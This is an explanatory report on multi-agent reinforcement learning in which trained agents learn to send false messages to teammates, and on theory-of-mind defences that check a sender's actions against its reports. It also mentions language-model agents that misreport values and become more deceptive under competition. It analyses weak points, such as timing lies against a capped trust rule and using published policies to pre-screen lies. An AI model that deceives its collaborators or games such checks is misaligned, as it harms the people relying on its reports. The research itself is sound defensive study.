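# Theory-of-mind defences in multi-agent systems: deciding whether to trust another agent's messages

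## The problem of trusting messages, and the terms needed

A theory-of-mind defence is a way for one artificial agent to decide whether to act on what another agent tells it. The receiver keeps a model of the sender, uses it to work out what the sender ought to do or say, and accepts the message only if the sender's behaviour matches. The idea appears mostly in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Teams of such agents depend on messages and usually have no way to question them.

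A team of robots is exploring a building. Each robot sees only the few metres around it and earns credit for entering a room that no robot has entered yet. One robot reports over the radio that the east wing is fully explored. A second robot, about to turn east, believes the report and goes west. This saves it a wasted trip if the report is true. If the report is false, the east wing still has unexplored rooms, and the first robot can collect the credit for them alone. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated roughly this situation as a grid-world coverage task, which later work on defences reused.

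### Partial views, policies and values

The robots exchange messages because none of them sees the whole map. The standard model of this problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes how, at each step, every agent chooses an action from local information only and then receives its own observation, while the team receives one joint reward. A single observation is rarely enough to tell what is going on, so an agent usually does better if it remembers its past observations and actions. *When to Communicate* (2026) explains the value of messages in terms of belief. Agents that have looked at different parts of the environment hold different probability distributions over its hidden state, and a message lets one agent clear up another's uncertainty.

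Amato cites an older result that if messages between teammates are instant, free and noiseless, the optimal policy is for each agent to share its observations at every step. Real channels have limits, so designers must also decide what agents send, when and to whom. But because the result assumes a shared reward, no agent has a reason to misreport, and the question of whether to believe a message never comes up.

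The rest of the subject needs three terms from reinforcement learning. A *policy* is the rule that takes an agent's history h to an action a, or to a probability for each action. The *value* of a history, V(h), is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it keeps following its policy (designers usually count later rewards for a little less). The action value, Q(h, a), is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

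A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Suppose a robot stands at a junction where its policy turns east 40% of the time and west 60% of the time. Turning east has an action value of 15 rooms and turning west has one of 10. The value of standing there is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 rooms, so east has an advantage of +3 and west has one of −2. Training would push the policy towards east. Another agent then reports that the east wing is done. The message becomes part of the robot's history, its estimate for east drops, perhaps to 4, and it goes west. The estimate should have dropped only if the report was true.

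### Why trained teammates believe what they hear

Most cooperative teams learn by centralised training, decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents train together with shared information, then act on their own observations and the messages they receive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. During training, the learning algorithm can use the full state of the environment, every agent's actions and even the agents' internal states. Often, it uses a *critic*, a network that estimates values from this wider information, to identify which actions were better than usual and train each agent's policy accordingly. At execution, the designers remove or ignore the critic, and the team loses access to the true map, which would have made it easy to check a robot's report.

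*Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) describes a typical design, in which the receiver adds the incoming message to its own observation and its policy acts on the combined input. The policy then relies on a teammate's report much as it relies on the robot's own camera. Training does not discourage this, because every sender in training was a teammate working for the same reward, and heeding messages increased that reward. Training included no false reports, so the policy could not learn how to handle them.

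A receiver's credulity depends on which senders it met while learning and whether it can keep learning afterwards, not on centralised training itself. Robots that each learned separately, but only among honest teammates, should be just as credulous as those trained with CTDE. CTDE makes the problem easy to see because it sharply separates training from execution, and the policy typically stays fixed after training, whoever joins the channel.

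### Three ways for a message to mislead

Adversarial communication means any messages that lead receivers to act against the team's interest, whether someone designed the messages or an agent learned to send them. The term covers at least three situations, and a defence that works well in one may do badly in another.

**A teammate with its own reward.** A cooperative agent learns to raise the whole team's reward, while a self-interested agent learns only from its own. Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that the self-interested agent's designers programmed it to disregard the other agents' rewards, not necessarily to be adversarial. Blumenkamp and Prorok expected it to send false information when agents compete for a limited pool of reward, as the robots do for unexplored rooms. Without that competition, false reports don't benefit it. The agent still has to go and collect its reward, and a receiver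 can sometimes watch it do so.

**An honest agent's messages can be changed on the way.** *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) considers an attacker that can arbitrarily rewrite some of the messages while trained agents act, and a victim that does not know which ones. The paper explains that an attacker would prefer this to hijacking a robot because a robot whose outgoing messages are rewritten behaves exactly as before, while a hijacked robot earns less reward than it should, which somebody may notice. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies a narrower case, where the adversary alters only the messages that a single agent receives. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) points out that wireless links are open to noise as well as attack, so messages can change without malice, and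 models a channel where each message has a fixed probability of being changed.

This second situation is difficult for a receiver that judges senders by their actions. The honest sender still acts on what it really saw, so its actions may well conflict with the altered report. The receiver should then drop the message without concluding that the sender is disloyal.

A **deceiver that models its receiver** chooses its messages by predicting what the receiver will do with them. If it knows about a defence, it can also predict which messages will get through. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning* separates white-box attackers, which know the victim's policy, from black-box attackers, which do not, and the white-box attacker is the obvious candidate for this kind of deceiver. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) locates the threat among the team's own senders and warns that coordination breaks down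 quickly as malicious messages spread from agent to agent. The line between this deceiver and a self-interested teammate is blurry. A self-interested agent can find a lie that benefits it by trial and error, without representing anyone's beliefs, while a deceiver with a model of its receiver can plan both the lie and a run of good behaviour to accompany it.

None of this makes every false message a lie. A robot with a broken sensor may report an empty east wing in perfectly good faith. In what follows, a sender lies when its report conflicts with what it observed itself; it makes an honest error when it reports what it observed and the observation was wrong. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, draw a further line between deceit and babbling, meaning messages from which a receiver can deduce nothing.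 They add that noise in transmission can cause plain miscommunication, which a resilient team has to allow for. (Their short paper is the main direct test of the defence at the centre of this subject, and it covers one benchmark.)

A false report sends the robot the wrong way whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal for the next decision. A burst of static is poor evidence about how the sender will behave in future. A broken sensor will probably mislead again, but not in a pattern that benefits anyone, while a liar will mislead again when it benefits from doing so.

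It is also unclear what "false" means when agents invent their own code, because learned messages are often lists of numbers with no agreed translation. One workable definition is that a message is false if a receiver, interpreting it as it would a teammate's, infers an observation the sender never made. Piazza and Behzadan avoid most of this difficulty by requiring agents to send the observation itself alongside the coded message.

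### Theory of mind as engineers use it

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of research on agents that learn to communicate, describes theory of mind as agents being aware of other intelligent entities and actively trying to model their cognitive states. This report similarly uses the term to mean an agent's model of what another agent sees, believes or wants, used to predict what that other agent will do or say. This definition does not require understanding or experience, so a small table of probabilities would qualify if it produced the predictions. Three forms of theory of mind matter for deciding whom to believe.

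The least demanding defence is for the receiver to simulate the sender with its own policy, which needs no extra training. Piazza and Behzadan describe this reasoning as "if I were them". The receiver works out what it would do and transmit in the sender's place, then checks whether the sender's behaviour fits the message. Suppose one robot reports a wall to the north and an open corridor to the east. A second robot feeds that report into its own policy, gets "go east", and checks which way the first robot went. The two robots must run the same policy, or the receiver must have access to the sender's. The simulation also predicts only what a loyal teammate would do, so when the prediction fails, the receiver learns that something is wrong but not what the sender wants.

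A second form is to learn a predictor of the other agent from records of its past observations, messages and actions. This can work even when the sender is quite unlike the receiver, which helps in a mixed team. However, it needs data, and the predictor can become inaccurate when the sender's behaviour changes.

The third is recursive reasoning about beliefs, in which the receiver represents what the sender believes, including what the sender believes about the receiver. A robot reasoning this way might ask whether its partner expects it to turn west on hearing the report, and whether its partner wants it to. An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of these nested levels it can represent, and researchers have used repeated games to study what happens when one player's depth exceeds the other's. Recursion seems a natural defence against a deceiver that models its receiver, but it is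 likely to require a lot of computation. Piazza and Behzadan note that explicitly modelling other agents' beliefs may require too much computation in a large system such as a robot swarm. They treat theory of mind as a guide to designing a defence and don't require any single mechanism.

### When to accept a message

However the receiver arrives at its opinion of the sender, it still has to act. Let p be its trust, read for the moment as the probability that the message is true. Let G be what it gains by believing a true message and L what it loses by believing a false one, both compared with ignoring the message. Accepting brings pG − (1 − p)L on average and ignoring brings nothing, so the receiver should accept when

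pG > (1 − p)L

or, rearranged, when p is greater than L / (G + L).

G and L are differences between action values. If the message is true, G is how much better the robot's action is when it believes the message than when it ignores it. A message that would not change the robot's action therefore has no immediate stakes. Amato describes a communication method, Variance Based Control, that uses this fact. An agent requests help only if its top two options look almost equally good, and its teammates reply only if what they know could change its choice.

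In the east wing example, believing a true report saves the second robot a wasted trip and lets it cover 10 extra rooms elsewhere, so G = 10. Believing a false report loses the team 30 rooms, so L = 30. The threshold is 30 / 40 = 0.75. With trust of 0.9, accepting the report gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 rooms on average, so the robot should believe it. With trust of 0.6, accepting it loses 6 rooms on average (6 − 12 = −6), so the robot should check the wing itself. If L were 190, the threshold would be 0.95, and trust of 0.9 would no longer be enough. The robot can therefore be right to believe a sender on one question but not on another, even if the sender's record hasn't changed.

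A theory-of-mind defence tracks a *trust belief*, the receiver's running estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the sender is cooperative. This differs slightly from p, the probability that the report is true, because cooperative senders make mistakes and self-interested ones often tell the truth. Suppose cooperative robots report correctly 95% of the time and self-interested ones 50% of the time. A trust belief of 0.6 then gives a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 probability that the report is true, which is above the 0.75 threshold. A receiver that used 0.6 as p would reject the message.

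A *false positive* is a cooperative agent that the receiver wrongly distrusts, and a *false negative* is a non-cooperative agent that it wrongly trusts. Both are failures of the defence. For example, suppose the receiver gets 100 reports with the stakes above, of which 90 are true and come from cooperative robots, and 10 are false and come from a self-interested one.

| What the receiver does | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | Net gain in rooms |
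|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everyone | 90 | 10 | 600 |
| Makes some errors of both kinds | 72 | 1 | 690 |
| Catches every lie, but distrusts 40% of honest reports | 54 | 0 | 540 |
| Believes no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The receiver that catches every lie ends up worse off than the one with no defence. Believing one lie (a false negative) does as much harm here as discarding three honest reports (false positives), but there are nine honest reports for every lie, so a suspicious receiver has many more chances to make the less harmful mistake. A receiver that catches every lie does better than one that believes every message only if it discards fewer than 30 of the 90 honest reports.

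## Simulation experiments on how agents learn to mislead

The examples so far used invented numbers. Blumenkamp and Prorok presented measured ones at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2020. In their experiments, an agent trained only on its own reward learned to send false messages, even though lying was not part of that reward.

### Three tasks on a grid

The main task, coverage, takes place on a map of 24 by 24 cells. Randomly placed obstacles fill 40% of the map, which leaves about 346 free cells. At each step, each of the six agents can move one cell in any of four directions or wait. An agent earns a reward of 1 for entering a cell that no agent has covered yet. Within a limited window around itself, it sees obstacles and the cells it has covered, but not the cells others have covered. Test episodes last 346 steps, long enough for a single agent to visit every free cell if it never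 wasted a move.

Split coverage has the same reward rule, but a line of obstacles with a one-cell gap divides the map in two. All the agents start in the left half, and only cells in the right half give a reward. The agents have to get through the gap and then divide the right half among themselves.

In path planning, 16 agents move around a 12 by 12 warehouse. Each has its own goal cell and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends there, up to a total of 50. Two agents can't occupy the same cell, and no agent can see where the others are, so they need messages to stay out of one another's way. Here the agents compete for space to move in, since each goal rewards only its own agent.

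### How one message reaches the whole team

Each agent uses an encoder, a type of neural network, to compress the picture in its window into a list of numbers, which serves as its message. Agents within a set distance of each other exchange messages, and a *graph neural network* combines them. This network treats the agents as points and the radio links between them as lines, and passes information only along those lines.

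Let X be a table with one agent's message in each row, and let S be a grid of ones and zeros that records which agents are in range of each other. Then SX gives each agent the sum of its neighbours' messages, S²X gives it the sum of what arrives over two hops, and so on. The network computes

X′ = XH₀ + SXH₁ + S²XH₂ + … + SᴷXHᴷ

where each H is a table of learned weights for that number of hops. A last small network turns an agent's row of X′ into probabilities for its possible moves.

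Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, with only neighbours in range, and send the single numbers 2, 5 and 1 as messages. The weights for zero, one and two hops are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Over one hop, A receives B's 5. Over two hops, it receives 3, which is C's 1 plus A's own 2 coming back through B. A's combined input is 2 + 2.5 + 0.75 = 5.25. If C sends 9 instead of 1, A's input rises to 7.25, even though A and C are out of range of each other. The real network rescales S and works with long lists of numbers, but the principle is the same. A cannot tell from the total which sender changed it, so a defence meant to discount only C's messages has to act before the network adds the messages up.

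### Training a team, then an intruder

The experiment has three stages. In the first, which lasts 20 million steps in the coverage task, the agents share a single policy and learn to work together. Each agent collects its own reward, but the training rule also reinforces actions that raise the rewards of the others. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that, under standard conditions, this rule leads to a local maximum of the team's total return.

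In the second stage they replace one member with a self-interested agent, which has its own encoder, network weights and policy. It trains for another 40 million steps while its teammates' policies stay fixed. Its parameters follow the gradient

g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) · Aⁿ ]

The sum runs over all the agents j, πʲ(aʲ | z) is the probability of agent j's action given everyone's observations, and Aⁿ is the advantage to the intruder alone. The gradient changes only the intruder's parameters. For the intruder's own actions, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes rewarding moves more likely. The intruder learns to lie through the teammates' terms. A teammate's move depends partly on the intruder's message, so a change in the intruder's encoder changes how likely that teammate is to turn west. If the intruder tends to get more reward when the teammate turns west, training pushes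 the encoder towards whatever message makes that turn more likely, whether or not the message is true, because the formula has no term for truth.

The formula also shows why competition matters. If a teammate's moves don't affect what the intruder earns, the terms for that teammate average out to zero, and training does not push the intruder towards misleading messages. When the number of cells is finite, every cell that a misled teammate fails to enter remains available to the intruder. Blumenkamp and Prorok checked this with a control experiment that put the team and the intruder in separate halves of a fully divided map, with the radio links intact. Switching the intruder's messages on or off then made no difference to performance. When they put the intruder in the same half as the team, it learned to mislead.

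The gradient passes through the teammates' fixed policies, so the intruder is trained with exact information about how each teammate would react to a small change in its message, which amounts to white-box access. An agent that could only observe which way its teammates turned would probably learn more slowly and might not find the same lies. The experiment shows that lying benefits the intruder and that an agent can learn to lie with white-box access, but it is weaker evidence about how often lying would arise without it.

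The third stage is re-adaptation training. The team starts learning again with the intruder present, and this time the intruder stays fixed.

### What the lies were worth

The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test episodes, with one standard deviation.

| Task and agent | Team alone, no messages | Team alone, with messages | Intruder silent | Intruder sends messages | After re-adaptation |
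|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: cooperative | 63.2 ± 5.9 | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 60.8 ± 2.7 |
| Coverage: intruder | – | – | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 32.9 ± 13.3 |
| Split coverage: cooperative | 38.9 ± 11.0 | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 50.8 ± 1.4 |
| Split coverage: intruder | – | – | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
| Path planning: cooperative | 22.4 ± 6.6 | 29.1 ± 6.0 | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
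| Path planning: intruder | – | – | 17.8 ± 19.8 | 37.7 ± 10.1 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

In the coverage task, the cooperative agents' score falls from 67.1 to 45.6 when the intruder sends messages, but only to 58.6 when it is silent. The intruder scores 103.7 with messages and 45.5 without, an increase of 128%. Sending messages raises its score by 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning.

In the coverage task, five cooperative agents and a lying intruder earn a combined return of 5 × 45.6 + 103.7 = 332, compared with 339 when the intruder is silent. In split coverage, the total is 265 either way. So the agents cover about as much ground by the end of an episode whether the intruder lies or stays silent, and the lies mostly move reward from the team to the intruder. Lying does much more damage in path planning, where the 15 cooperative agents lose about 19 each, or 287 together, roughly fourteen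 times the intruder's gain of about 20.

The 67.1 baseline appears to be for a team of five, since six agents averaging 67.1 would have covered 403 cells, more than the map contains. If so, part of the fall from 67.1 comes from adding a sixth agent, not from its messages. The sixth agent takes 45.5 cells, which lowers the average for the other five by about 9 and predicts a return of 58.0, very close to the 58.6 in the table. Lying then accounts for the drop from 58.6 to 45.6, or 13 cells per agent, rather than the full 21.5.

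### Reading the messages

A drop in the team's return shows that the messages do harm, but they could still be meaningless noise. To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, the interpreter, to invert the cooperative agents' encoder and reconstruct the sender's observation from its message. They scored the reconstructions by mean average precision, which is 1 when a reconstruction picks out the right cells perfectly.

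In their coverage example, the interpreter scored 0.82 on a cooperative agent's message and 0.29 on the intruder's. The scores were 0.66 and 0.11 in split coverage, and 1.00 and 0.32 in path planning, where the intruder misreported its goal. A low score alone doesn't show that a message is misleading, because the interpreter learned only the team's code. It would also score low on noise, or on a truthful message in a different code.

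In a second, more convincing test, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter on the graph network's output to recover each receiver's estimate of what the whole team had covered. In the coverage example, this estimate scored 0.84 when the intruder was silent and 0.38 when it sent messages. In split coverage, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.42. The receivers ended up with a wrong map, and the intruder earned more reward as a result. This comes close to the working definition of a false message given earlier.

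### What a defence has to beat

Re-adaptation training alone brings the cooperative agents back to 60.8 in coverage, 50.8 in split coverage and 27.1 in path planning. The coverage score is slightly above the 58.6 they score with a silent intruder. A defence that removed every false message and changed nothing else should therefore score about 58.6 in coverage, and it would be unfair to expect 67.1.

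In all three tasks, the intruder does worse after re-adaptation than it did when silent. One possible reason is that it learned its policy with teammates that moved out of its way, and they no longer do. Another is that the team learned to interpret its lies, since lies that follow a pattern still carry information. The experiments don't separate these explanations. They also keep the intruder fixed while the team learns, so they don't show what would happen if it could respond with new lies. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work. Re-adaptation also requires the designers to have the intruder, or something like it, to train against, so the case for a test-time defence rests on situations where they don't have one.

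Communication also helps much more in some tasks than in others. In coverage, a team scores 67.1 with communication and 63.2 without it, a loss of 6%. A receiver that distrusts nearly everyone can still score quite well on this task, because false positives lower the score so little. The loss without communication is 26% in split coverage (from 52.9 to 38.9) and 23% in path planning. A good result in split coverage would therefore be much stronger evidence for a defence than the same result in coverage.

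Final returns understate what messages contribute, however. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) reused the coverage task and also measured progress after 58 steps, the time that six perfectly coordinated agents would need to finish. By then, cooperative teams with messages had covered about 71% of the map, and a team without messages only 45.9%. The difference had nearly disappeared by step 345, because even badly coordinated agents eventually cover the whole map. With a lying intruder, the agents together had covered 44.5% after 58 steps, about the same as agents that moved at random with a preference for uncovered cells, so the lies had eliminated the whole gain in speed, a loss that final totals would not show.

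Another problem with using 63.2 to measure the effect of ignoring everyone is that the returns in the table are from the end of training, so the figure most likely belongs to a team that learned to manage without messages. A team that learned to use messages and then rejects them all may perform differently. *Coverage Control in Multi-Robot Systems via Graph Neural Networks* (2021) tested this in another coverage simulation, with ten robots. Robots that trained without communication slightly outperformed Lloyd's algorithm, a standard hand-designed method. But when the researchers cut the links of a team trained with two-hop messages, its performance dropped severely because its network was receiving inputs unlike those in training. A defence that discards too many messages could cause a similar drop in its own team's performance.

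### Later uses of the benchmark

No independent group appears to have published an exact replication. The two closest follow-ups both changed the setup. Mitchell and colleagues, who include both original researchers, altered the encoder and limited messages to one hop. Their unfiltered intruder covered 43.1% of the map, against 10.0% for the average cooperative agent, a wider gap than in the first experiment.

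Piazza and Behzadan are a separate group, but they ran the original code. They trained a team of five for 6 million steps per stage and had every agent always take its most probable action. As a check, they also made the intruder send correct messages. The team then performed about as well as it did with a silent intruder, so most of the harm came from the false content and not from having a competitor on the map. They also found that the intruder's gains were direct losses for the team, which agrees with the totals above.

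In *The Power in Communication*, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) cite the original finding but test their method on other tasks. The method trains agents to depend less on messages, so they needed environments with more than one acceptable solution.

Recent experiments with language models have produced similar behaviour, but these agents write ordinary text, so their lies don't depend on a gradient through the receiver's policy. In one game in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent sees the true values of a set of grid cells and reports them to a second agent, which chooses first. The first agent often misreported the values so that the second would leave the better cells. Its most common lie was to report a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, which changed the receiver's ranking of the cells while keeping the report believable. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model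 agents in a bidding game became more deceptive under competition without being prompted to deceive, although other language models judged what counted as deceptive.

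## How a receiver can check a sender's actions against its messages

The intruder in the coverage task lies about the map, but it still has to drive to the free cells to collect its reward. Its teammates can compare its messages with its moves, which often conflict when it lies. Piazza and Behzadan based their defence on this comparison. The defence runs while the trained agents act, doesn't need an intruder to train against, and starts over in each episode.

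### From a report to a predicted move

Piazza and Behzadan start from *cheap talk*, the game theory term for messages that bind nobody and don't themselves reduce the sender's payoff. In their simplest case, one player announces its next move, and the other waits to see whether the first player makes it. If so, Piazza and Behzadan call the message self-committing, or consistent.

A robot's report is harder to test, because it describes what the robot sees and not what it will do. The receiver uses its own policy to get from one to the other. At each step:

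1. The sender transmits its raw observation, in a form that people can read, as well as the usual coded message.
2. The receiver feeds the reported observation into its own policy, which gives the action it would take in the sender's place.
3. The receiver watches what the sender actually does.
4. One step later, the receiver compares the two actions and counts the sender's action as consistent or inconsistent.
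5. It raises or lowers its trust in the sender, and the new trust belief determines whether it uses the sender's messages.

This consistency check tests whether the sender behaved like a loyal teammate that had seen what the report describes. A liar fails if it goes somewhere that its own report gives it no reason to go. The check doesn't test whether the report was true. A robot with a broken sensor passes, because it acts on the same wrong readings that it reports.

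### Measuring the mismatch

Requiring exactly the same action would be too strict, since two moves are often about equally good. Piazza and Behzadan instead measure how much worse the sender's action looks than the receiver's choice:

ρ̂ = V(s_j, π_i(s_j)) − V(s_j, π_j(s_j))

Here i is the receiver, j is the sender and s_j is the observation that the sender reported. π_i(s_j) is the action the receiver would take given that observation, and π_j(s_j) is the action it saw the sender take. V with an action as its second argument is the action value, written Q earlier. The sender's action is inconsistent with its message if the gap ρ̂ is larger than a threshold ρ.

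Suppose robot A reports open floor to the east and north, and nothing worth visiting to the west. From that report, robot B estimates a value of 15 rooms for going east, 14.6 for north and 10 for west, so B would go east. With a threshold of 1, going north is consistent with A's report, because its value is only 0.4 below the best. Going west is inconsistent, because the gap is 5. If A does go west, it may well have seen unexplored rooms there and left them out of its report.

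If A finds a better move than B would have chosen, the gap is negative, so the action also counts as consistent. Piazza and Behzadan give no value for the threshold, although it sets the balance between false positives and false negatives.

The receiver needs value estimates to calculate the gap, so it has to keep a critic, which designers normally remove after training. This critic has to work from a single agent's observation rather than the full state of the environment, because the receiver has only the sender's report.

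The formula also assumes that the policy always picks the same action for the same observation. At the earlier junction, a receiver that predicts the more likely turn will be wrong about an honest sender 40% of the time. Piazza and Behzadan's agents avoid this error because they always take their most probable action.

For policies that choose at random, they suggest collecting samples during training, measuring the mismatch in each with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and using the mean as the threshold. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, but their formula applies it to two value estimates, which are single numbers. It therefore needs a further step, such as turning the values into action probabilities. The mean also looks too low for a threshold. If honest agents' mismatches followed an exponential distribution, for instance, 37% would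 exceed the mean.

### From verdicts to trust

The receiver keeps two counts for each sender. Let C be the number of consistent actions so far, D the number of inconsistent ones and t the current time step. Trust starts at 1, because the receiver has no evidence against anyone yet. It then changes by a step size s times a running share:

after a consistent action, trust rises by s × C / t

after an inconsistent action, trust falls by s × D / t

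Piazza and Behzadan compare this to a credit history. The latest action determines whether trust goes up or down, and the sender's record determines by how much. In their experiments, they used a "learning step multiplier" of 3.7, which probably means s = 3.7.

That is a very large step for a trust value that should stay between 0 and 1. A first inconsistent action at time step 2 lowers trust by 3.7 × 1/2 = 1.85, which is more than the whole range. If the first inconsistent action comes at time step 100, it lowers trust by only 0.037. An honest robot that does something odd at the start of an episode therefore loses all its trust, while a robot that starts lying late loses very little at first.

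Every cooperative agent runs the same policy and critic on the same report, so all agents that see the sender's move reach the same verdict. Each agent computes its own trust belief, but it would learn nothing from a teammate's opinion about a move they both saw.

### An honest sender and a liar over ten steps

Suppose an honest robot and a lying robot each send ten reports, and the receiver sees every move. The honest robot's actions fit its reports except at step 4, when it turns away from an open corridor because a third robot has told it something the receiver doesn't know. The liar reports truthfully at steps 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. At the other five steps, it reports that an open corridor is blocked and then drives down it. The receiver judges each action one time step later, and it updates the counts before it updates the trust.

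With s = 3.7 and no limits on trust, the receiver's trust in the honest robot is 1 + 1.85 = 2.85 after one action and 24.1 after ten. Its trust in the liar also rises at first and ends at 5.4. That trust never drops below 1, so the receiver would believe the liar throughout. Piazza and Behzadan report that their defence tended to distrust agents too readily, which fits badly with unlimited trust, so their program presumably keeps trust within limits.

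The obvious fix is to cap trust at 1 and stop it falling below 0. The table shows the resulting trust after each action. The Beta columns give a standard statistical estimate from the same history.

| Step | Honest: action fits? | Honest: capped trust | Honest: Beta estimate | Liar: action fits? | Liar: capped trust | Liar: Beta estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0.80 | – | 1 | 0.80 |
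| 1 | yes | 1 | 0.83 | yes | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.86 | yes | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 0.88 | yes | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | no | 0.26 | 0.78 | no | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 5 | yes | 1 | 0.80 | no | 0 | 0.70 |
| 6 | yes | 1 | 0.82 | yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | 0.83 | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8 | yes | 1 | 0.85 | no | 0 | 0.62 |
| 9 | yes | 1 | 0.86 | yes | 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | yes | 1 | 0.87 | no | 0 | 0.60 |

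The receiver's capped trust in the liar jumps between 0 and 1. A consistent action raises it from 0 to 1 whenever C / t is at least 1 / 3.7, or 27%, and an inconsistent action lowers it from 1 to 0 whenever D / t is at least 27%. When both shares are above 27%, trust depends only on whether the latest action was consistent.

Suppose the receiver accepts messages when its trust is above 0.75, the threshold from the earlier exploration example. It then believes the lies at steps 4, 7 and 10, each of which follows a consistent action. It rejects the true reports at steps 6 and 9, each of which follows a lie. This order of lies is particularly bad for the capped rule. If the liar had lied at every step from step 4 onwards, the receiver would have believed only the first lie.

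A smaller step size stops the jumps but doesn't solve the problem. With s = 0.37, the liar still ends with a trust of 0.71 after lying in half its reports, because each consistent action raises trust about as much as an inconsistent one lowers it.

The Beta columns come from the Beta-Bernoulli model, which treats each verdict as the toss of a coin with an unknown probability of landing on "consistent". The receiver describes its uncertainty about that probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, work like counts of earlier consistent and inconsistent actions. After C consistent and D inconsistent actions, the estimate is

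(a + C) / (a + b + C + D)

The table uses a = 4 and b = 1, as if the receiver had already seen four consistent actions and one inconsistent one. The honest robot's estimate ends at (4 + 9) / 15 = 0.87 and the liar's at (4 + 5) / 15 = 0.60. With the same threshold, the receiver accepts all of the honest robot's reports. It believes the liar at steps 4 and 5 and never again in this episode. With the Beta estimate, the receiver therefore takes one more lie to stop believing a persistent liar than with the capped rule, but a single consistent action doesn't cancel a record of inconsistent ones.

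If this estimate starts at exactly 1, the receiver has ruled out inconsistent actions in advance, and no evidence could change the estimate. Piazza and Behzadan say theory of mind often relies on Bayesian models, but their own update isn't Bayesian.

The Beta estimate gives the chance that the sender's next action will be consistent, but a trust belief should give the chance that the sender is cooperative. To calculate that, the receiver needs to know how often each type of agent acts consistently. Suppose cooperative agents do so 95% of the time and self-interested agents 50%. Each consistent action then multiplies the odds that the sender is cooperative by 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, and each inconsistent one multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1. If trust starts at 0.8, it is 0.73 after step 4 for both robots. By step 10, it is 0.99 for the honest robot and 0.001 for the liar.

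This calculation separates the two robots far better, but only because it includes a figure for self-interested agents. Piazza and Behzadan's receiver has no model of how such an agent behaves. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) studies games where some players conceal which side they are on. It assumes that everyone knows the policy for each role but not who has which role, so an observer can compare how well each role explains an action. The paper argues that this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds because the set of known policies could be very large, but a large set helps only if it contains a policy close to the real intruder's.

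### What the pseudocode leaves open

The capped rule in the table is only one reading of the method, which Piazza and Behzadan present as two algorithms in pseudocode. The line that should update the trust belief adds or subtracts but never stores the result, so in a program that followed it exactly, trust would stay at 1. The pseudocode also includes no limits on trust. Algorithm 1 sets the counts to zero at the start of a procedure that should run after every step, which would erase the sender's record each time. The surrounding text describes a running sum, so the counts almost certainly have to persist.

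Algorithm 1 updates the counts by testing the value gap, while Algorithm 2 updates the trust belief by testing whether the sender's action is exactly the one the receiver's policy would pick. A sensible reading is that the exact match determines whether trust rises or falls, and the counts determine by how much. Suppose robot A goes north when B would have gone east, and the value gap is only 0.4. The exact match fails, so trust falls by s × D / t. But if A has a clean record, D is 0, so A loses no trust for choosing an almost equally good move.

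That reading works less well in the opposite case. Algorithm 1 measures the gap from the action that the critic rates highest, while the formula measures it from the action that the policy picks. These actions may differ because the policy and critic are trained differently. If the critic rates the policy's choice at 13 and another action at 15, an honest sender that follows the shared policy has a gap of 2 in Algorithm 1. With a threshold of 1, Algorithm 1 counts the action as inconsistent, while Algorithm 2 raises trust. The higher count then increases the penalty for the honest sender's next real mismatch. This problem doesn't arise in the ten-step example because both tests give the same result for every action.

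It is also unclear how agents turn trust into a decision. Piazza and Behzadan write that agents choose whom to trust based on their probabilities. This could mean a fixed threshold, or a random draw that would have them believe an agent with trust of 0.26 about a quarter of the time. The shorter version in the conference proceedings omits the algorithms and refers readers to public code. Neither version specifies these details, so anyone who wants to reproduce the method exactly has to get them from the code.

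### What the check needs

Piazza and Behzadan assume a team whose members all share one policy. If the members have different policies, the check easily produces false alarms. For example, if robot A is too wide for a corridor that robot B would take, A looks dishonest to B every time it avoids that corridor.

They suggest that agents with different policies could give their teammates a way to evaluate those policies, much as people upload public encryption keys to a shared server. But unlike a public key, which doesn't help anyone forge a message, a published policy lets a liar work out in advance which false reports will pass. Someone would also have to verify that each published policy is cooperative, because a selfish agent that published its own policy would match it perfectly.

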